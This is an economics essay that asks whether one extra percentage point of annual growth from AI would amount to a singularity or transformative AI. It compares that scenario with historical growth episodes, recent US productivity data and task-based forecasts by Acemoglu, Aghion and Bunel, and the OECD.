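If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth in both Germany and the United States, after twenty years both are 21.5% richer than they would have been, and the United States is still 21% ahead of Germany. A table of incomes like the one above would have larger numbers but the same percentage gaps. We therefore could not measure the effect of AI by the gaps between rich countries, or conclude from unchanged gaps that it had no effect.

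The gain would also lack some of what people enjoy about living in a richer country. An American on holiday in Lisbon benefits from earning more than the Portuguese, because lower local wages keep restaurants and hotels cheap. If Portuguese incomes rise as fast as American ones, the American has a higher income at home, but that advantage does not grow.

Whether the gains spread depends partly on competition. In *Europe's Tech Lag*, Krugman argues that when technology companies compete, higher productivity lowers prices for consumers everywhere. He expects many of the benefits to spread even if a few firms keep large profits, which he says Europe can limit with antitrust law.

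He is more worried about access. In the essay on European decline, he writes that Europe can no longer be sure the United States and China will always let it have the technologies they develop. If they withheld the new methods, a gap of 21.5% could open between countries that are level today. The gap would look ordinary in a table of incomes, but the poorer country would lack methods that the richer one had, which is not the case between Germany and the Netherlands now.

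## Has a leading economy ever grown a point faster for two decades?

Real GDP per person in the United States has never grown by 3% a year for twenty years, except in periods that begin in the Great Depression or end in the Second World War. The country has led the world economy for more than a century, so economists usually treat its growth record as that of the frontier.

Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts American GDP per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 prices, a nearly 17-fold rise. The table gives his growth rates by period, except the figure for 1929 to 1950, which is calculated from the others. The last column shows how far income at the end of each period was above or below the level it would have reached by growing at a steady 2% from the period's first year.

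| Period | Growth per person, per year | Income at the end, compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% | −13% |
| 1929–1950 | 2.4% | +9% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% | +12% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% | −4% |
| 1995–2007 | 2.13% | +2% |
| Twenty years with an extra point | 3.00% | +21.5% |

In the best of these periods, 1950 to 1973, growth was half a point above 2% a year for 23 years. An extra point a year for twenty years would add nearly twice as much.

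The result depends on the dates chosen. *Real US Per Capita GDP 1870–2001* (2012), an anonymous blogger's tabulation, lists average growth by decade. Pairing neighbouring decades gives about 2.8% a year for 1941 to 1960, which includes most of the Second World War, 2.5% for 1961 to 1980 and 2.1% for 1981 to 2000. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates give only about 2.8% a year for 1958 to 1978, even though that period was chosen to make peacetime growth look high by starting in a recession and ending in an expansion.

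Growth above 3% has lasted for shorter periods. World Bank figures in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* show growth of 3.3% a year from 1960 to 1969. Growth of 2.7% a year over the next eleven years would have brought the twenty-year average to 3%, but growth in the 1970s was about 2.2%.

### Recovery from the Depression

From 1933 to 1953, American income per person grew by about 4% a year, twice the usual rate. Much of this was recovery. Factories and workers stood idle in 1933, and putting them back to work raised output without new methods. According to Jones, income per person was already passing its old peak by 1939. Growth over periods ending in 1944 looks impressive for a different reason. Military production had temporarily raised output, which fell when peace came.

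Measuring from 1929, before the collapse, removes most of this distortion and gives growth of about 2.4% a year up to 1950. That is still two-thirds of a point faster than in the sixty years before 1929, so some of the acceleration was real. *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that productivity rose rapidly in manufacturing, electricity and rail transport during the 1920s and 1930s. It adds that wartime research and firms' experience of producing at full capacity improved aircraft, radar and computing.

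### Output per hour after the war

The United States comes closer to an extra point when growth is measured by output per hour in business. According to Baily and colleagues, this grew by 3.34% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.55% a year from 1973 to 1995. Growth in the 25-year postwar boom was therefore almost 1.8 points faster than in the two decades that followed. It was only about 0.8 points faster than the average for 1948 to 2013, which Jones puts at 2.5% a year.

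Income per person grew more slowly than this during the boom, partly because the business figures leave out government, where statisticians more or less assume that productivity does not grow. Income per person also depends on how many hours the population works. An extra point of growth in output per hour would therefore depart less from the record than an extra point in income per person.

Baily and colleagues call these years a "golden period". They attribute nearly two-thirds of the growth to total factor productivity (TFP), the part that more capital and better-educated workers do not explain. Power plants and steel mills became much more productive, supermarkets replaced small shops, and companies reorganised so that mainframe computers could handle their payrolls. The exact sources of the growth are hard to identify, and economists still disagree about why the boom ended in the early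 1970s. Possible causes include the price of oil, new regulation, slower growth in research spending and the completion of the interstate highways.

American growth from 1948 to 1973 is the nearest a frontier economy has come to what the forecasters describe, and it did not depend on one dominant invention. American life changed a great deal in those years, but historians remember them as a long boom.

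### The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the best evidence that a small rise in growth can mark a historic break. In a column on Marginal Revolution, Cowen puts British growth at about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, a period many regard as the take-off, and about 2.4% a year from 1831 to 1873, when it was strongest.

Cowen does not say whether these rates are for the whole economy or per person, but they match the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's estimates for total output. From 1760 to 1780, Britain's population grew about as fast as its output, so income per person hardly rose. From 1831 to 1873, population grew by roughly 1.2% a year, and income per person rose by only about 1.2% a year. Cowen used the figures to argue that growth in the Industrial Revolution was "hardly astonishing", and adjusting them for population growth strengthens his argument.

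Modern estimates by Crafts, Stephen Broadberry and others put British growth per person at about 0.3% a year in the decades before 1760, not much more from 1760 to 1830, and a little over 1% from 1830 to 1870. Growth therefore rose by somewhat less than one percentage point over most of a century.

Estimates for larger areas show growth rising by similar amounts. Jones gives growth per person in Western Europe and the United States as 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24% from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94% from 1900 to 2006. For the world as a whole, DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, gives about 0.15% a year for 1500 to 1800, 1% for the nineteenth century and 2% for the twentieth. Growth was about one percentage point faster in the age of railways than in the age of sailing ships, and about one point faster again in the twentieth century. Anyone who expects AI to add another point can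 fairly reply to sceptics that the previous two increases of that size changed the world.

But both of those increases lasted. Twenty years of growth at 1.24% would have made people about 24% richer than twenty years at 0.15%. If growth had then fallen back, historians would probably describe 1820 to 1840 as a prosperous generation. Because the faster growth continued, average income in the West was 21 times as high in 2006 as in 1820. Cowen makes the same point about Britain's best period, which he says was "'revolutionary' only if sustained over longer periods of time". Ball's forecast covers about twenty years, so the Industrial Revolution supports calling the extra growth a historic break only if it continues afterwards.

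The starting point was also very different. At 0.15% a year, income rises by 9% in sixty years, so most people would have noticed little progress in their lifetimes. At 1.24%, it doubles. Going from 2% to 3% raises income after sixty years from a little over three times its starting level to almost six times. That is a larger gain in absolute terms, but the earlier step from almost no growth to steady growth has already led people in rich countries to expect their children to live differently from their grandparents.

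The Industrial Revolution was slow partly because building steam engines was long a small share of the economy, a limit that may not apply to AI. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, explain that an industry's direct contribution to growth is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy. Steam engines improved very quickly, but building them did not reach 4% of British GDP until the 1860s, about a hundred years after they arrived. Producing and delivering software already makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies, so improvements in software affect national figures much sooner.

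Cowen still gives a reason to expect delays. A steel factory may need a railway nearby, and a railway needs agreement on the width of its tracks. Such arrangements took decades to work out, and a large software industry does not remove the need for them.

### Fast growth without a singularity

Electrification barely shows in the national growth rate. The anonymous tabulation gives 2.04% a year for 1920 to 1929, and Jones's figures imply about 1.8% a year for 1900 to 1929. Output rose rapidly in the factories that installed electric motors, but they were only part of the economy.

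In a more recent article that the blog Conversable Economist quotes, Jones agrees with Barak that the great inventions of the past 150 years apparently left America's long-run growth rate unchanged. Taylor, who writes the blog, suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If he is right, AI could be as important as electricity and still not lift growth above 2%. We could then see its benefit only by comparing actual growth with the slower growth we would have had without it.

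Western Europe and Japan grew much faster after the Second World War. Maddison estimates that income per person rose by about 4% a year in Western Europe and 8% a year in Japan between 1950 and 1973. Growing at 4% instead of 2% for twenty-three years leaves a country about 56% richer, more than twice the gain from one extra point for twenty years. Germans still call this period the economic miracle, and the French call it the thirty glorious years. Much of the growth came from rebuilding and catching up, so it shows how much life can improve in two decades but not whether a frontier economy can grow as fast.

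Growth often speeds up by two percentage points, twice the extra point considered here, but an acceleration of that size lasting two decades in a leading economy would be unusual. In *Growth Accelerations* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik found more than 80 cases since the 1950s in which a country's growth per person rose by at least two percentage points, to at least 3.5% a year, and stayed high for at least eight years. To exclude recoveries, they also required income to end above its earlier peak. Most of the cases were in countries well behind the leading economies, and many did not last much beyond the eight years.

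The United States once gained nearly a point a year on another leading economy. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, which uses Maddison Project estimates, American income per person drew level with Britain's in 1880 and was 26% higher by 1907–09. This implies that the United States grew about 0.8 points a year faster than Britain for almost three decades. Some historians think it was already ahead in the 1870s, in which case its growth advantage was smaller. The change mattered greatly for the balance of power, but the United States achieved it with growth slightly below 2% a year because Britain was growing even more slowly.

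The computer boom is a closer parallel to AI. From 1995 to 2004, output per hour in American business grew by 3.26% a year, according to Baily and colleagues, compared with 1.55% in the previous two decades. By the end of those nine years, output per hour was about 16% higher than it would have been on the old trend. That is about three-quarters of the gain from an extra point of growth a year for twenty years, in less than half the time. Income per person accelerated less. According to Jones, it grew by 2.55% a year from 1995 to 2001 and by 1.72% a year from 2001 to 2007.

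Economists agree about the main cause of this boom, and Baily and colleagues note that such agreement is rare. The chipmaker AMD began to sell processors as good as Intel's, so Intel brought out faster chips sooner. Computers became better and cheaper, and businesses bought many more of them. Large retailers such as Wal-Mart used the new technology to reorganise their supply chains and drove less productive shops out of business.

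The boom ended when these sources of growth weakened. TFP in the computer and electronics industry grew by about 10% a year during the boom and by 2.2% a year from 2004 to 2023, as much of the production moved abroad. In retail and wholesale trade, TFP growth fell from 2.55% a year to 0.17%. A chain of shops can reorganise around computers only once, so this part of the gain was a level effect, much like the gain from the light bulb.

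Some people thought the computer boom was the start of something larger. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the think tank where Hammond works, looks back at an essay that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in January 2001. Kurzweil, who later wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, noted that growth had recently exceeded 5% a year and argued that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5%. His data were good and the acceleration was real, but it was nearly over. From 2002 to 2024, total American GDP grew by more than 3.5% in only two years, 2004 and 2021, and in 2021 the country was recovering from the pandemic.

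### American productivity since 2019

The United States may be in another such boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures output per hour in nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. The yearly figures here come from the March edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the others from the December edition (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
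|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.3% |
| 2021 | 2.1% |
| 2022 | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2023 to 2025, 0.9 points above the rate from 2007 to 2019. Against that baseline, one could argue that the extra point has nearly arrived. But growth was only 0.2 points above its average since 1947, so it may just have returned to normal.

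The result also depends on the starting year. Output per hour fell in 2022, and starting from 2021 instead of 2023 lowers the average to 1.6% a year, almost the same as in the slow decades after 1973. As with the years after 1933, some of the growth since 2022 may make up for an earlier fall.

Bontadini and colleagues find a larger change. They calculate that annual growth in output per hour rose by 1.2 points, from 0.8% between 2012 and 2017 to 2.0% between 2017 and 2024. They estimate that software's contribution rose from 0.4 points a year to 1.0, which accounts for half of the acceleration. About a third of the later contribution came from rising productivity in the software industry. The rest came from businesses throughout the economy, which increased their software capital per hour of work by nearly 10% a year.

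This is good evidence that software has become important to American growth. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because Bontadini and colleagues treat all software as a stand-in for AI, including the many programs unrelated to it. They acknowledge that linking the acceleration to advances in AI would take further research. The comparison also starts from what they call historically low growth, and the 2.0% that followed is slightly below the average since 1947.

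Economists at the Federal Reserve are more doubtful. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they completed most of their analysis in June 2026 and report that adoption is growing rapidly.

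The signs are stronger in the industry closest to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The computer boom also began with very rapid gains in one industry, but those gains would not have spread without retailers and wholesalers.

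The most recent figures are the least reliable. BLS first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised this to 4.9% in December. The revision also raised growth over the year to 2.4%, from the 2.1% reported in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Revisions can also lower the figures. In March, BLS put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, but a later release, which Used Car News reproduces in *Productivity Increased in Q4*, puts it at 1.8%. Mutikani's (2026) Reuters report on the December figures, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the surge could explain why employers were adding so few jobs while GDP grew strongly, but warns that productivity is volatile from quarter to quarter.

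By a rough calculation, an extra point of growth would take about twelve years to stand out from this noise. From 2021 to 2025, yearly growth typically differed from its average by about 1.8 points. If that is normal, and if each year's deviation is independent of the last, a three-year average has a margin of error of about two points in either direction, twice the size of the effect. A twelve-year average has a margin of about one point. Five years that include the aftermath of a pandemic are a poor sample, and calmer years would shorten the wait. A larger rise would also show sooner. By the same calculation, the computer boom, at 1.7 points, would have stood out after four or five of its nine years.

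## Which definitions of singularity and transformative would it meet?

Growth of 3% a year never becomes a singularity in the strict sense, however long it lasts. Output doubles about every 23 years and is finite at every date. A mathematical singularity needs growth that speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the simplest equation for it is:

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

Here Y is output, and a and b are constants. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, g = a × Y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate stays at a forever, which is ordinary compound growth. If b is above zero, every increase in output raises the growth rate, which raises output faster still. The growth rate then follows this formula, where g₀ is its starting value and t is the number of years:

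g(t) = g₀ / (1 − b × g₀ × t)

The denominator shrinks to zero when t = 1 / (b × g₀), and both growth and output then become infinite. Suppose growth starts at 2% and b is 1.455. Growth takes about 17 years to double to 4%, less than 9 more to reach 8%, and about 4 more to reach 16%. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a little over 34 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop describing the economy by then.

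Some historical data resemble this curve. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, by its researcher Tom Davidson, includes estimates that growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve of this type to data going back to 10,000 BCE, and it reaches infinity by 2047. Under the formula, the first two dates imply that b is about one half. With that value and an end date of 2047, world output should now be growing by roughly 9% to 10% a year. Davidson puts actual growth at about 3%, far below the curve's rate.

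### One average, two futures

The example's values are chosen so that growth averages 3% over the first twenty years. The table compares this path with steady 3% growth. Its rates compound continuously, so the lead over a 2% baseline in year 20 is 22% instead of the 21.5% that annual compounding gives.

| Year | Steady growth | Income (start = 100) | Accelerating growth | Income (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
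| 0 | 3% | 100 | 2.0% | 100 |
| 10 | 3% | 135 | 2.8% | 127 |
| 20 | 3% | 182 | 4.8% | 182 |
| 25 | 3% | 212 | 7.3% | 244 |
| 30 | 3% | 246 | 15.7% | 413 |
| 33 | 3% | 269 | 50% | 918 |

The two countries have the same income in year 20, but one of them is fourteen years from the point where the equation breaks down. A forecast of one extra percentage point of growth a year, on average over twenty years, therefore does not rule out a singularity.

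After twenty years, it might not be possible to tell from the growth figures which country is which. On the accelerating path, growth averages 2.4% in the first decade and 3.6% in the second. If growth is as noisy as American productivity has been since 2021, the difference between two ten-year averages has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the 1.2-point rise. By year 25 there would be little doubt, because growth would have averaged almost 6% over the previous five years.

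In May 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad distinguished accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. He was replying to Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, in the discussion below Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper. Sevilla had argued that standard growth models predict a singularity if AI can replace most human work, and that even weaker assumptions allow growth up to ten times faster than today's. Thorstad replied that a tenfold jump is accelerated growth, while the singularity hypothesis is about accelerating growth. Sevilla had also mentioned China's growth of 10% a year or more in the 2000s, and Thorstad pointed out that constant growth of 10% isn't accelerating.

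A steady extra point is accelerated growth, while the path to infinity in the table is accelerating growth. Thorstad's own paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, does not follow this distinction. It lists "accelerated growth" as one of three parts of a singularity hypothesis, along with a quantity that grows and a resulting break in human history.

Thorstad went further and called it deeply misleading to suggest that growth had been accelerating for most of human history. In his view, the world had moved from slower to faster growth without the rate rising continuously. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, replied that this sounded very similar to saying that growth had accelerated over time. They could agree on every figure and still disagree, because a series of jumps looks like smooth acceleration when the data points are centuries apart.

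Growth can accelerate without output ever becoming infinite. If the growth rate rose in a straight line from 2% to 4% over twenty years, it would average 3%, one point above where it started. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 12% after a century, and output would still be finite at every date. The strict singularity requires the growth rate to rise faster and faster, so evidence that growth has picked up, or is still picking up, is not enough to show one.

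### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that should appear before growth explodes. He started from the observation that information can't replace goods such as food. Production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information, so rapid progress in computing need not speed up the whole economy.

Whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch to an input when its relative price falls. If it is above one, firms buy so much more of the cheaper input that its share of total spending rises. Computers then account for a growing share of production, and because they help to produce more computers, growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below one, computing becomes very cheap but hardly matters, and labour and materials limit growth.

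Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and computing capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth changes little for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital, because a tiny share of an enormous economy is still a large amount.

He defines the singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. This is looser than the mathematical definition. In his model, growth rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date.

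Nordhaus then applied six tests to American data ending around 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has updated three of them and added other indicators. The table gives his results and the lab's ratings as of July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
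| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

Even the two positive results imply that the singularity is far away. Capital's share of income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches about 80%, which would happen around 2100 on the existing trend. The share of information technology would take more than a century to rise far enough. Nordhaus added that economists did not understand well why capital's share had risen, and that some suspected housing or measurement errors.

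The lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, follows twelve indicators and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." It rates two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. Output growth and productivity growth are rated neutral, and real interest rates mild. Interest rates should rise before explosive growth, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless they earn a high return.

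The strong ratings are less impressive than they sound. The lab compares recent data with a range of outcomes simulated from the years up to 2019, but it centres that range on the level of the trend in 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before will end up near the top. The lab chose this method deliberately because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. But both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began before generative AI. They are also closely related to the two signs that Nordhaus found, so the updated tests add very little to his findings.

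Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output as a singularity approached. The lab thinks this might happen at first, but that output would eventually grow faster than capital because each machine would produce more and more. It leaves this comparison out of its tests because it cannot say whether faster growth in capital or in output would count as evidence.

Income shares could still distinguish the two paths in the earlier table sooner than growth itself. Growth on the accelerating path is only 2.8% in year 10, which would look unremarkable. But if the cause were machines replacing workers throughout the economy, capital's share of income should already be climbing well above its old trend, and a steady extra point of growth doesn't require such a rise.

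### Thresholds the extra point fails

Most writers on AI use a growth rate as their threshold instead of a mathematical singularity. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by world growth of 20% to 30% a year. Davidson calls growth explosive when it exceeds 30% a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) is more exact, requiring world output in a year to be more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes rapid recovery from a disaster, which makes American growth after 1933 look so high.

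In the discussion of Thorstad's paper, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested using "singularity" for an economy that grows more than tenfold within a decade. He chose a number that people who predict a singularity would consider modest but everyone else would consider extreme. The table shows the result of growing at each threshold rate for twenty years.

| Threshold | Growth per year | Output after twenty years (today = 1) |
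|---|---|---|
| Extra point in one frontier economy | 3% | 1.8 |
| Extra point in every country | about 4% | 2.2 |
| Nordhaus | 20% | 38 |
| Cotra | 20% to 30% | 38 to 190 |
| Cotton-Barratt | 26% | 100 |
| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | 30% | 190 |

The extra point falls far short of all these definitions, so the choice among them makes no difference. Even the figure that assumes every country gains the point is generous, since AI may raise growth mainly in rich countries.

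Davidson also argues against a forecast he calls the "standard story", in which growth continues roughly as it has for the past 150 years, or possibly rises to 4% a year. An extra point everywhere would bring world growth to about 4%. One extra point therefore counts as a version of business as usual under Davidson's classification, even though he takes explosive growth seriously.

One extra point would also be within the normal range of an expert forecast that Davidson cites. On average, the experts surveyed expected world output per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Davidson cautions that the experts did not consider themselves specialists in such long forecasts, and that nobody had asked them about advanced AI.

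### Ten times the progress

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models a research project as many tasks, some for people and some for machines, in which the slow tasks hold back the rest. He is not the Charles Jones whose figures for American growth appear above. Barak explains on Windows on Theory that Benjamin Jones reserves the word "transformative" for AI that produces tenfold productivity growth, an increase on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

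If tenfold refers to the rate of growth, productivity would have to grow by about 20% a year instead of 2%. The extra point would raise growth to 3%, which is one and a half times as fast. If tenfold refers to the level of productivity, reaching it would take 78 years at 3% growth, compared with 116 years at 2%.

Barak also works out a formula for one case of Jones's model, in which machines already do half of all research tasks and bottlenecks are moderately strong. The speed of research, compared with today's, is:

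9 / [(2 − ρ)/√λ + 2ρ]²

Here λ is how many times as productive the machines become, and ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. With no change, both are 1 and so is the result. To make research ten times as fast, machines would have to take over a little more than half of the tasks people do now, even if they were infinitely productive. To make it one and a half times as fast, they would only have to become about five times as productive at the tasks they already do, without taking over any others.

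This suggests, but does not show, that the extra point needs a much smaller technical advance than transformative AI in Jones's sense. The formula gives only the immediate effect on research. Later discoveries may be harder to make, and the whole economy may not speed up as much as research does.

### Comparable to the Industrial Revolution

Economists can disagree about whether one extra percentage point meets the looser definition, AI with an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, partly because there is more than one way to compare changes in growth. Erdil and Besiroglu say the Industrial Revolution raised growth by a factor of ten or more, so an equivalent change today would take growth from about 3% to 30%.

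Benjamin Jones objected to this reasoning in a review of Davidson's report. If growth was 0.3% a year before the Industrial Revolution, it rose tenfold, but if it was 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Nobody would conclude that infinite growth is possible now. The increase in percentage points hardly depends on the early estimate, and he puts it at about three. He considers 30% growth very unlikely and says it would be "not technically a singularity" but would feel like one. He reckons that at that rate people would be 1,000 times richer after 25 years, though the exact figure is closer to 700.

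Davidson replied with an imaginary debate among economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. Another, who would have been proved wrong, says that growth has risen by only 0.3 points and that growth of 3% would be crazy. Davidson accepted part of the objection and relied less on the ratio afterwards, but he proposed counting only growth rates that lasted while world output doubled several times, which would exclude the tiniest rates.

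Going from 2% to 3% growth is trivial as a ratio next to a tenfold rise, but large in percentage points. The extra point is a third of the total historical increase in growth that Jones reports, and about as large as the increase in growth per person during the nineteenth century. Jones's method, which uses percentage points, is better for describing what has happened because it doesn't depend on guesses about ancient growth. It is less suited to judging how much life changed, because the first point of growth was a greater break with the past than a later one would be.

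Even if growth is compared in percentage points, the extra growth would have to last longer than twenty years to match the Industrial Revolution. The Stanford lab's definition is stricter because it requires a change at least as important as the Industrial Revolution that also happens much faster. A gain of 21.5% in twenty years would be fast enough but too small.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines transformative AI by how it works rather than by a growth rate. Under this definition, AI is transformative if it makes capital such a close substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. In the simplest case, robots build robots, and growth no longer requires more workers or more productive ones.

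Growth of 3% could technically meet this definition, which contains no number, but that would be surprising. In one version of the model, land and other natural resources earn 5% of income, and growth settles at twenty times the rate at which technology improves. Growth would then be only 3% if technology improved by 0.15% a year, about a ninth of the pace that produces 2% growth in the same model today. In this version, AI could also be transformative without a singularity, because growth jumps to a much higher rate and then stays there.

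### The gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses "singularity" in a way that requires no particular growth rate. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the world was so far much less weird than one might expect. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning people soon take each new ability for granted. Fortune (2026) contrasts this gradual change with Kurzweil's prediction that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045.

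An economy with the extra point could easily meet Altman's description. Incomes would pull ahead of where they would otherwise have been by about 1% a year, and people would get used to each improvement without any single year standing out. But an economy with no extra growth could also meet it, since people in rich countries have been getting used to wonders for 150 years. Meeting the description therefore wouldn't show whether AI had changed the course of the economy.

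In the same post, Altman calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval" form of self-improvement and considers a more demanding scenario, in which researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. A decade's work in a year is the tenfold speed that Jones requires. The extra percentage point of growth corresponds to about a year and a half of ordinary progress in a year.

Older uses of "singularity" concern machines more than GDP. Nordhaus quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Thorstad told Sevilla that his own paper was about this technological singularity, in which machines rapidly become far more intelligent than people, rather than the economic one. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, saw no real distinction between the two,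 because economists think new technology is the main cause of long-run growth.

Under Thorstad's distinction, a technological singularity could happen without an economic one. If people built machines far cleverer than themselves, but law, inadequate robotics or a shortage of electricity limited what the machines could do, growth might rise by only one percentage point for some time. We therefore could not tell from the growth rate alone whether such machines existed.

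Some of the dispute over the extra point is therefore about words. A follower of Altman who calls it a singularity and a follower of Davidson who calls it the standard story can expect the same income in every year, so data can't settle which of them is right. They disagree about what will happen only if one of them also expects the growth rate to keep rising or machines to take over most work.

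## Would AI growth settle at one extra point?

Most forecasts of one extra point or less come from counting tasks. An economist estimates what share of the economy's work AI could do or speed up, what share of that work firms will find worth handing over, and how much firms save by handing it over. The economist then multiplies the three numbers to get the rise in productivity.

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, sets out the inputs behind Acemoglu's low estimate. AI can affect 20% of American tasks, and firms will profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs on these tasks fall by 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of what the tasks cost, so their total cost falls by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a rise in TFP of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 points a year.

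Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because the experiments behind the 27% mostly tested tasks that are easy to learn. When he allows for harder tasks, the total falls below 0.53%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* lists as examples of hard tasks diagnosing a cough, hiring the right candidate and teaching a class of teenagers. Success at these depends on a lot of context, and it may take a long time to find out whether someone did them well.

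Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the research and get a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Such a difference doesn't require extreme assumptions. For example, if AI could help with half of all tasks, firms used it for half of those, and it halved the labour cost, the gain would be about 7% over ten years, or just under 0.7 points a year. Each of these inputs is only about twice Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them together.

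Aghion and Bunel reach their better-known range of 0.8 to 1.3 points differently, by assuming that AI would raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. A comparison with the American computer boom gives 0.8 points, and one with electricity in Europe in the 1920s gives 1.3. This avoids guessing about individual tasks, but whether AI belongs in the same class as computers and electricity is a large part of what people disagree about.

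Some of these figures measure TFP and others measure output per hour, which rises by more than TFP because higher TFP makes it worth buying more machinery. Aghion and Bunel estimate that each point of TFP adds about 1.5 points to output per hour in the long run. Their 0.68 points of TFP therefore become about one point of output per hour, and Acemoglu's 0.07 becomes about 0.1.

The OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year, for countries such as the United States and Britain, is already in output per hour. The OECD starts from a saving of about 30% on each task. It then adds the gains to industries from cheaper suppliers and subtracts something for the Baumol effect, in which industries with slow productivity growth come to make up more of the economy. In several other G7 countries the gains are up to 50% smaller, because industries that can use AI are less important there and firms adopt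 it more slowly.

One recent estimate is higher than all of these. Peter McCrory, chief economist at the AI company Anthropic, compares how long people's tasks take with and without its models. In September 2026 he told a Harvard audience that current models, as people use them now, could add 1.8 points a year to growth in output per hour, according to Zhao (2026) in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. This assumes that the time savings spread gradually through the whole economy over ten years. McCrory added that firms must first spend heavily on reorganising their data and work. The people who already use AI for a task are probably the ones it helps most, so others may save less time.

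### A second decade

Nearly all these estimates cover ten years, so predicting an extra point for twenty requires an argument about the second ten. The task formula produces a total gain, which economists divide by the number of years they expect adoption to take to get a yearly rate. For Europe, economists at the International Monetary Fund use almost the same inputs as Acemoglu but spread the gain over five years instead of ten, which is partly why they get about 0.2 points a year.

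Automating a fixed list of tasks cannot add an extra point of growth a year for long. If firms automated every task on Acemoglu's list, and labour on those tasks became free, TFP would rise by only about 11%. Allowing for extra investment, output per hour would rise by about 17%, still less than the 21.5% that an extra point produces in twenty years. To reach 21.5% with the same formula, even with the extra investment, the share of tasks affected, the rate of adoption and the saving in labour costs would each have to be about 63%. AI would therefore have to take on much more than the desk work covered by most of these studies, or lead to new products and faster research.

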